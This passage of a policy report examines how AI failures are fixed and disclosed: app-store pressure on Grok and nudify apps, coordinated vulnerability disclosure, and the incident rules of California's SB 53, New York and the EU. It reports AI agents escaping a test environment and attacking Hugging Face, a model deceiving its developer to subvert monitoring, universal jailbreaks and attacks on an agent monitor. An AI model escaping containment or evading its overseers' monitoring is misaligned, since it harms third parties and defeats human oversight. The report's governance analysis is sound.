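Laidlaw (2010) points out in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not profit from the misconduct they could prevent. App stores do, because they take up to 30 percent of what users pay inside an app. It is doubtful that this income explains the stores' inaction, though Campaign for Accountability suggests it may. The apps in the January investigation had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million, split between two of the world's richest companies. More likely, the stores did not act because testing thousands of image editors with hostile requests takes staff time, and they faced few consequences for not doing it.

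Removal is also a weak punishment for a small developer. One of the apps, WonderSnap, had earned about $50,000. If its developer can submit the same tool again under another name, removal may cost less than a decent filter, in which case it would not be a deterrent even if detection were certain.

Some safeguards are easy to add, however. The Polish maker of an app for trying on clothes told the investigators that it had strengthened the filters on its Android version that same day. WonderSnap's developer apparently already had a filter but applied it unevenly. The Android version produced a topless video on request, while the iPhone version refused the same prompt but then agreed to make a video of the woman dancing in a bikini. This was only one test of one app, but the difference is the kind we would expect if developers took more care with the store they feared more.

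In an April letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple how many nudify apps it had found through its own processes and how many of those it had acted against (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). These questions correspond closely to detection and follow-through in the model. If Apple published the answers, outsiders could compare them with independent counts and see whether detection or follow-through needed more work.

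### A customer that wants fewer limits

Apple had pushed xAI to add restrictions, but a customer can use the same kind of power to weaken a safeguard. In 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on how customers could use its technology.

In the model, such a customer raises the cost of keeping a promise. Suppose again that a safeguard costs $10 million, and that a customer with a $60 million contract is 50 percent likely to leave unless the developer drops the safeguard. Keeping it then costs $40 million on average, because the expected loss from the contract adds $30 million. Another gatekeeper that threatens a $100 million loss would need a more than 40 percent chance of catching and punishing the breach, up from 10 percent without this customer.

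The Pentagon might reply that an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how its armed forces use a tool, which is a serious argument about who should set the limits. Even if it is right, commercial pressure doesn't reliably favour safety, because a gatekeeper pushes for whatever it wants. If the developer has published its limits, people outside the negotiation can at least notice when those limits change.

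### Apple's conflicts of interest

xAI and X were already suing Apple when it threatened to remove Grok. They had filed an antitrust case in Texas in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT, a rival chatbot from OpenAI, into the iPhone's operating system. The suit also accused Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in the App Store (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*). Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive.

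The lawsuit could have made Apple either more lenient or more severe. Removing Grok would have given the plaintiffs a vivid new example of suppression, so Apple had a reason to be lenient and accept "substantially improved". But Apple also had a partnership with OpenAI, a competitor of Grok, so a suspicious observer could read any severity as a favour to its partner. Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* describes a closely related problem, in which a company runs a marketplace and also competes with the businesses that depend on it.

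In September 2026, xAI and X dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. The terms are undisclosed, and Constantin notes that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding by the court. There is no public evidence that the lawsuit affected Apple's review of Grok, or that the review helped end the lawsuit. Apple could dispel much of the suspicion by publishing the tests that Grok failed in January and the ones it later passed, because anyone could then run them on ChatGPT.

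Cloud hosts and payment processors have a more obvious conflict of interest, because the developer is their customer. Eckstein and Shapira find a similar problem with the outside firms that companies hire to check their legal compliance, since the executives who buy these services do not necessarily want the checkers to get in their way. A host that earns a large share of its income from one AI developer would be unlikely to cut off service over a broken safety promise.

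### Private regulators

A gatekeeper's threat works best when the developer has no alternative, which is also when the gatekeeper can most easily abuse it. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, a witness called dominant firms "de facto private regulators" and gave the app stores' high commissions as an example. The same dominance that lets Apple charge those commissions made its warning to xAI frightening.

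Natasha Tusikov's book *Chokepoints* is associated with the broader worry that such companies become unaccountable regulators. Laidlaw explains that this would matter because private gatekeepers can take on work traditionally done by public bodies without the norms of public service that usually come with it. Older theories of gatekeeping also treated the people subject to it mainly as sources of misconduct and paid little attention to their rights. Few people would object if Apple rejected an app that undresses strangers as "just plain creepy", but Apple could use the same words to reject a life-drawing tool or a frank guide to sexual health, and the developer would have little power to make Apple explain the rejection.

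Defenders of gatekeepers reply that gatekeepers act faster than states, and the record supports this. Facebook mobilised within days of Apple's threat, and Apple acted faster than Ofcom over Grok. When abusive images are spreading rapidly, a delay of several months means many more victims. But in the Facebook, nudify and Grok cases, the app stores acted only after journalists or campaigners had publicised the harm.

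Governments can also require gatekeepers by law to act as enforcers. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require companies to reserve a right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those that break the law. He thinks this gives overstretched regulators promising tools, but warns that a badly designed version would create "unaccountable authority". It could also make gatekeepers too cautious. If a law fined Apple and Google for every nudify app in their stores, they might ban all face-swapping apps, including the 30 that refused every attempt by the Cornell and Georgetown researchers.

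A lighter duty would require app stores to publish their decisions. A store could remove or reject an app as quickly as it does now, but within a month it would have to name the rule the developer broke, describe the test the app failed and offer an appeal. Developers would learn what the store expects, and everyone else could see whether it treats its partners and opponents alike. The store could leave out details that would help abusers. This duty would not have slowed Apple down in January, because the explanation could come after the decision.

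## What are the reasons for keeping remediation confidential?

Defenders of confidential remediation make four arguments: publication can help attackers, people admit less when they expect punishment, private talks are quick, and trade secrets are valuable. These are good reasons to keep some details of a repair secret, and to keep more of them secret until the repair is finished, but much weaker reasons for never telling the public that anything was wrong. Computer security researchers have debated the first argument for decades, and their compromise is useful for thinking about the other three.

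### Publication can help attackers

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to give dangerous help. If she publishes it before the developer has blocked it, which may take weeks, anyone can use it in the meantime. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one exists.

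Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 software flaws that attackers had exploited, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. They found that when someone published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies did not act faster. But working attack code is about the most dangerous thing a researcher can publish, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of a bare notice that a flaw exists.

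AI safeguards raise the same concern. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. A general account of the training will seldom reveal a specific weakness, but an exact description of a safeguard might, for example by explaining how a classifier (a program that flags forbidden requests or answers) makes its decisions. The paper proposes that developers publish a summary of their safeguards and send the details to trusted evaluators.

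This argument barely applied to Grok in early January, when people were requesting the images in public posts that anyone could read. Apple would have taught abusers nothing by announcing that the app had broken its rules. The argument became stronger later, once users relied on less obvious wording, but Apple could have announced the violation without revealing that wording.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

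Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a process in which the person who finds a software flaw works privately with the vendor, the product's maker, before the details become public. CERT/CC's guide describes the stages but sets no single deadline. Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who look for flaws in widely used products, adds one. Under the rules in its disclosure FAQ, Google Project Zero (2019) handles a typical case like this:

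1. A researcher finds a flaw and sends the vendor a private technical report, with a warning that the vendor has 90 days to fix it.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch, often with the researcher's help.
4. If the vendor releases the patch within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it.
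5. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway. It allows 14 more days only if the vendor commits to releasing a patch in that time.

When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. These included Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, for which the FAQ lists 216 days.

Google's researchers adopted the 90-day deadline after more than a decade of letting vendors set the timing. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published only 95 without a patch. That is a good record, but Google gives no equivalent figure for the earlier period. Google also understands that some vendors have dealt with Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline, so part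 of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested the effect of disclosure more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated that disclosing an unpatched flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the best evidence here that publicity speeds up repairs, but it is old, and researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish.

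Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis of the team's data from 2001 to 2003, shows why that choice matters. The raw figures pointed the other way, with publicly disclosed flaws staying unpatched for longer. The blogger suggested this was because researchers kept the worst flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, he concluded that private disclosure made patches about 35 percent slower. But he seems to have misread or mislabelled his model, so the reanalysis is poor support for either side. As he labels the variable, the positive average effect he calculates would mean that private disclosure made patches faster.

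### The 2025 change at Project Zero

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a little information much sooner. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline (Willis, 2025), but it still withholds the technical details.

The purpose of disclosing that a report exists is to warn companies further down the supply chain. For instance, a chipmaker may fix a flaw in its driver, but people whose phones use the chip remain exposed until the phone makers include the fix in their own updates. A phone maker that knows a report exists can ask the chipmaker about it.

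Willis argues that the notices will not help attackers, because until the deadline Project Zero withholds anything it believes would materially help someone find the flaw. He concedes that the notices will bring unwelcome attention to some vendors with nobody downstream to warn, but thinks having a simple rule for everyone matters more.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were past their deadlines and still unfixed. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest dated from 17 March. Google's researchers thus made Google's delays public without revealing how to attack its phones. The list is less informative about whether users are safe, because for most of the fixed flaws it gives the date when the first user's device received protection as "unknown".

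### Why the deadline matters

The deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret by stalling. The vendor knows from the first day that the details will come out, and the finder decides when. Confidential remediation without a deadline lacks this protection, even though it also begins with a private conversation.

As far as outsiders know, Apple set no date for telling the public about Grok. A 90-day deadline counted from 9 January, when the senators wrote to Apple, would have fallen on 9 April, a few days before NBC News published its story. So the public learned of Apple's threat at about the time a deadline would have required, but only because a journalist obtained Apple's reply to the senators. The public also learned less than a deadline could have guaranteed, since the moderation plan and Apple's test results remained secret. The seven-day rule is arguably the better comparison,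 because users were already exploiting the flaw. Under that rule, Apple would have had to tell the public in January.

The comparison between chatbots and ordinary software is imperfect. If xAI changes Grok on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, so there is no need to wait 30 days for people to install it. But a developer that has released a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A software patch can close a particular flaw for good, whereas a filter may stop one request and miss a slightly different one. AI developers should therefore report both what they changed and what still gets through.

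Even a published deadline needs someone to enforce it. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, and it plans to give the software's makers less time after it reports a flaw. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, makers will get 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 days for a lesser one, down from 90, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic can grant extensions and says it will try not to send more reports than the makers can handle.

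Open-source projects may need extensions to disclosure deadlines. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. That share will rise as the projects work through recent reports, and some reports are probably false alarms, since 3,225 had not been independently checked. Still, many open-source projects rely on volunteers, and a short deadline does not give them more time to fix flaws. This is a serious objection to applying Project Zero's rules everywhere, but a much weaker one to applying them to a company with xAI's resources.

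Anthropic has been slow to publish too. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since its rules allow delays. VulnCheck could notice this only because Anthropic had published both the rule and a record of its reports.

Anthropic keeps more control over when researchers can disclose flaws in its own products than it gives the projects whose software it examines. In one version of its terms for outside researchers, Anthropic asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation, though it supports their right to publish eventually.

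Anthropic's public ledger takes a more promising approach. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, called a hash, while the finding is still secret. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a different one. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. xAI could have published a hash of its moderation plan in January. Apple and xAI could then have kept the plan private for as long as necessary, and later readers could have checked that nobody had rewritten it. A hash cannot show that a plan is good or that it is the only one.

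### People admit more when admissions are safe

If every admission leads to a headline or a fine, people will admit fewer problems and may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, since they would have to disclose what they found.

American aviation has the best-known answer to this problem. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, funds it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who wrote them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and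 the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes its findings, including the probable cause. NASA also publishes the near-miss reports, but removes names and other identifying details first, so pilots can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it. Researchers can search the reports in a public database, and NASA sends out safety alerts and a monthly newsletter about them.

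The system is therefore a strong argument for protecting the person who reports a problem, but a weak one for keeping the problem secret. An AI company could likewise promise not to punish an engineer who reports that she disabled a filter by accident, but that promise would not justify hiding from the public that the filter was off for a week.

NASA can also promise confidentiality credibly because it doesn't regulate pilots. Apple, by contrast, wanted xAI to explain what was wrong with Grok and could remove the app if it disliked the explanation. A sensible developer tells a company with that power what it needs to know to approve the next update and little else. The candour argument therefore supports having developers confide in a neutral body that cannot punish them.

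Such a body would find it harder to disguise its sources than NASA does. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and readers would recognize the company behind a report about "a chatbot built into a large social network". The body could delay reports or combine several companies' incidents into one, but readers would then learn less from each report.

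### Private talks are quick

Confidentiality lets people share unfinished work without having a lawyer approve every sentence. Charnock and colleagues describe how this helped when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies gave government testers access to classifiers that the public could not use. The testers found several ways around the protections, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

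David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Neither company would have given this kind of access to an outsider who planned to publish each finding the same day.

Confidential testing can still be reported publicly afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their own accounts of the government testing in 2025, although they could choose what to include. Readers would learn more if the government testers also published how many serious weaknesses they had reported and how many remained unfixed.

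Private talks can also be slow, as Google's researchers found before they adopted deadlines. Apple got results from xAI within weeks, but its threat and the publicity probably sped this up more than privacy did.

### Trade secrets have value

A developer may have spent millions of dollars working out how to train a model or detect misuse. If it had to publish the method, competitors could copy it for free, and the developer would have less reason to invest in another.

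Disclosing some facts about AI development could also worsen competition between companies. Charnock and colleagues discuss one example, the share of a developer's computing power that goes to models it uses internally. If one company revealed that it had suddenly shifted much of its computing power to automating AI research, its rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a rough summary of the figures, or give them only to regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

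Their paper covers models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code, but its divisions would suit public products too.

| Subject | Safer to publish | Safer to share privately |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, and broad differences from the public models | Detailed computing figures, and the origins of a new model until shortly after its release |
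| Use | The kinds of task the models perform | The exact workflows, and how much the models do without supervision |
| Safeguards | The general types of protection, and the training methods that shape behaviour | How particular monitors and classifiers work, and the weaknesses that tests exposed |
| Governance | How staff can raise concerns, and how the company handles them | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

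Most of the table concerns how much detail to publish. On almost every subject, a developer could publish something without giving much away. How a filter works may be a trade secret, for example, but disclosing that it failed last month would only embarrass the developer. The paper acknowledges that developers will be reluctant to reveal weak practices. It argues that sharing reviews in confidence can reduce public embarrassment, and that finding weaknesses early is worth the embarrassment that remains.

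Outsiders cannot easily check summaries. A false summary will embarrass a developer only if someone eventually sees the evidence, and the developer decides who sees it unless the law says otherwise. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but they are too optimistic in thinking that developers have little incentive to mislead, on the grounds that a written statement could be used against them later. METR's recent assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is more reassuring, because all four companies gave METR's staff access to their most capable models.

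### Telling other developers

Developers can also warn one another in confidence. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. If one member finds a trick that defeats its safeguards, the others can test their own models against it before criminals learn of it. Private sharing therefore has some of the benefits of publication. However, small developers outside the Forum get no warning, and neither do the schools and hospitals that use the models.

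Confidentiality agreements can also stop useful warnings from spreading. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, but Anthropic later loosened them so that important findings could reach more defenders.

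Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a more open arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Outside researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form, developers would run disclosure programmes that protected good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure would pass reports to everyone who might be affected. Researchers need a way to share reports widely because many AI models have similar weaknesses. Someone who found a way past Grok's image filter could reach the makers of other image tools with one report, instead of contacting each company separately.

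Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties during the secret period, because it has seen such arrangements lead to more leaks and slower patches. CERT/CC also warns that a secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. The sensible compromise is to tell everyone early that a problem exists but tell only a few people how to exploit it. In January, for example, Apple could have published one line saying that it had found Grok in breach of its rules on sexualised images, when it had complained, and when it would publish its findings.

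## What must developers publish, and what may they report in confidence?

In January 2026, the AI safety laws did not require Apple to publish anything about Grok's failures, and they probably did not require xAI to either. The main American law, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), as the flood of images on X was growing. It requires developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, but they often don't have to report it when something goes wrong, and when they do, they have to tell only the state.

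### Who has to comply

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers first set that figure at $100 million but raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill.

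Smaller developers have fewer duties than large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk tests. The act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the start-up cannot be fined under the act for failing to report an incident.

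### What the public can read

A large developer must publish its safety framework and comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year, but the developer may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken its promises, and readers may rely on the old version for up to 30 days before they learn of the change.

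Developers must publish the transparency report, usually as part of a system card, by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold could make many small changes to a model without publishing anything new.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a reader might learn that a developer had removed two pages about its biological weapons tests on public safety grounds. She couldn't tell whether those pages contained an embarrassing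 result, but she would know what to ask about, and the Attorney General could seek the original in a lawsuit. The public gets no such notice of what is withheld when a developer makes a private commitment to Apple.

No official has to approve a redaction in advance. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, according to the text in AGORA's archive. A federal contract could therefore, in principle, keep secret information that the act would otherwise make public.

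Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This is a little unfair, because large developers must also publish summaries of their test results, though nobody outside the company has to check those results. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

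### What only the state can read

Developers send their confidential reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so they may never start for a developer that monitors its models badly.

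Large developers must also tell the office about the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They send a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments.

The Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports might contain details that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That justifies secrecy while a developer is still fixing a flaw, but the exemption from the public records law has no end date.

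From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must send them a similar report on what employees have reported. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal use, so the public may never learn what those summaries contained, even in general terms.

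The first incident report may be nearly empty. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met the legal threshold. If an incident does qualify, officials may still have to remove most of the detail to hide which developer was responsible. A report with no incidents would show only that the office had reviewed none that met the threshold, but many readers would take it to mean that the year had been safe.

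### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens during a test designed to produce such behaviour.

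The definition leaves out some alarming events. If a thief copied the complete weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt or another condition applied. A model that escaped control and did $900 million of property damage would probably also fall outside the definition if it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer. Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that caused harm.

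The best-known test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI did not have to report it mainly because it apparently killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 also excludes some safety evaluations, but only from the category about deception, and only when the test is designed to elicit that behaviour. A test of hacking skill isn't obviously such a test, so the public broadcaster KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

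Such a narrow definition doesn't serve the law's purpose well. In their Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues explain that the act is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use to make later policy. Near misses are some of the best evidence, because lawmakers can learn from them before anyone dies. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how officials should sort that information as a question the state still has to settle.

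*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that governments try out safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly, much as American aviation protects pilots.

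### What employees can report

An employee may be the only person able to show that a published report is false. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that her employer has broken the act. These protections don't cover giving the information to a newspaper.

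An employee can sue if the developer retaliates against her for a disclosure. If she shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

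*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for its whistleblower protections. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection safety engineers get, but it is closer to the truth for contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill altogether. Employees in other jobs still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. A saleswoman who reports that her company has violated SB 53 therefore has some protection, but she probably has none if she reports a practice that is dangerous but legal.

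### How New York and the EU compare

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but Fischer and Presta note that they use essentially the same definition of an incident. Officials in both states will therefore hear about the same kinds of rare events as California's officials, but sooner.

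The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has also advised that cybersecurity breaches count, though this guidance isn't binding.

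Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

| Rules | Public | Regulator only | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Reports of most near misses |
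| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | A framework similar to California's | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Reports of most near misses |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and model reports, and serious incidents without undue delay | An independent investigation after an incident, or routine sharing of lessons with other developers |

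California gives the public more to read, and the EU gives its regulator more. Neither makes developers publish a report on each serious failure.

### Would these rules have exposed the Grok problem?

xAI was very likely a large frontier developer in January 2026, since the revenue test counts affiliates such as X. But its framework had to cover only catastrophic risks. Its transparency reports had to list general restrictions on use, which might include a ban on undressing real people, but not how often Grok broke them. If a separate and much smaller model makes Grok's images, xAI may not have owed a transparency report for it at all.

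The images were not a critical safety incident either. Even if abuse on this scale seriously injured more than 50 people, as a lawyer might argue, a catastrophic risk must also come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Grok made the images at its users' request and did none of these things.

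Apple was required to disclose even less. SB 53's reporting duties apply to companies that train frontier models, and they don't require an app store to reveal what it learns about another company's model. The act does let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Apple could have reported the images that way if they had qualified. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it would have made no difference because its definition of a safety incident is much the same.

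The EU's rules come closest. Sexualised images of children and non-consenting women could plausibly infringe fundamental rights. If Grok's model was powerful enough for the AI Act's strictest duties to apply, xAI may have had to report the images to the AI Office. But that report would have been confidential, and Apple would have had no duty to file one. European women whose photographs Grok altered might have known no more about the cause than American women did.

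Governments mainly deal with such images through other laws, which cover intimate images and online platforms. The UK and EU investigations of X, for instance, are based on platform law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

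These laws matter far more to the people in the pictures than SB 53 does. They can stop the abuse, punish it or get the images taken down. But they generally don't make a developer announce that its image filter has failed, explain why, or warn other companies that make similar tools. A legislature that wanted these disclosures would do better to require them in its platform or intimate-image law than to broaden the definition of a catastrophe.

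### How telling a regulator differs from telling Apple

SB 53's incident reports and xAI's moderation plan for Apple are both confidential, but the reports count as regulation and the plan as a private deal, partly because the law compels the reports. A developer that has a critical safety incident must report it to the state even if no one has threatened the developer. xAI gave Apple a plan because it wanted to stay in the App Store, and it could have given up the iPhone app instead.

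Lying to a public authority also carries a legal penalty. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether in public or in a confidential report. A large developer that breaks this rule can be fined, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that lied to Apple might be removed from the store, and Apple might be able to sue it. But Apple would have to discover the lie and decide that acting on it was worthwhile, and SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone what it had found.

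Elected representatives can also follow up on a report to the state. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not expressly give the same permission for summaries of internal use. Legislators who receive a report can ask officials what they did about it, and can change the law or the agency's budget if they are dissatisfied with the answer. In the Grok case, three senators learned of Apple's threat only after writing to the company.

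A regulator can also publicly reject an inadequate report. After OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Apple similarly rejected updates to Grok, but those rejections were not public at the time.

Apple can remove an app within hours, whereas SB 53 gives California no power to halt a model and limits fines to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million in late amendments.

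### Do regulators have the staff and the will?

Incident reports are of little use unless someone competent reads them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but not to investigate them, and gives it no new power to inspect developers' systems. A report need only describe the incident in a "short and plain statement". Most disaster officials could not judge from a few paragraphs whether a company had regained control of its model.

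California and the companies it has to supervise are recruiting the same kind of people, those who understand these systems. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The state will probably struggle to match the companies' pay.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has at least shown that he is willing to act. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks and accused it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested that accusation yet. If it is true, even the Attorney General of the largest state had trouble getting information from a developer, which supports the sceptics. The caption of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable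 Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, so the state's options go beyond SB 53's modest fines.

The federal government may be a less reliable recipient. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Still, no federal law clearly requires developers to report when their agents break out.

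A federal scheme could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's incident rules, if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. Those standards do not have to require developers to send reports to California. If the office accepted such a scheme, it could have much less material for its annual report.

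These are good reasons to doubt that confidential reporting will lead to much enforcement soon, but weaker reasons to prefer a promise made privately to Apple. A report to a passive regulator still creates a dated record that a more active successor can compare with the developer's later claims. Apple can keep its correspondence with xAI private indefinitely unless a court or legislature obtains it.

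### What California may change

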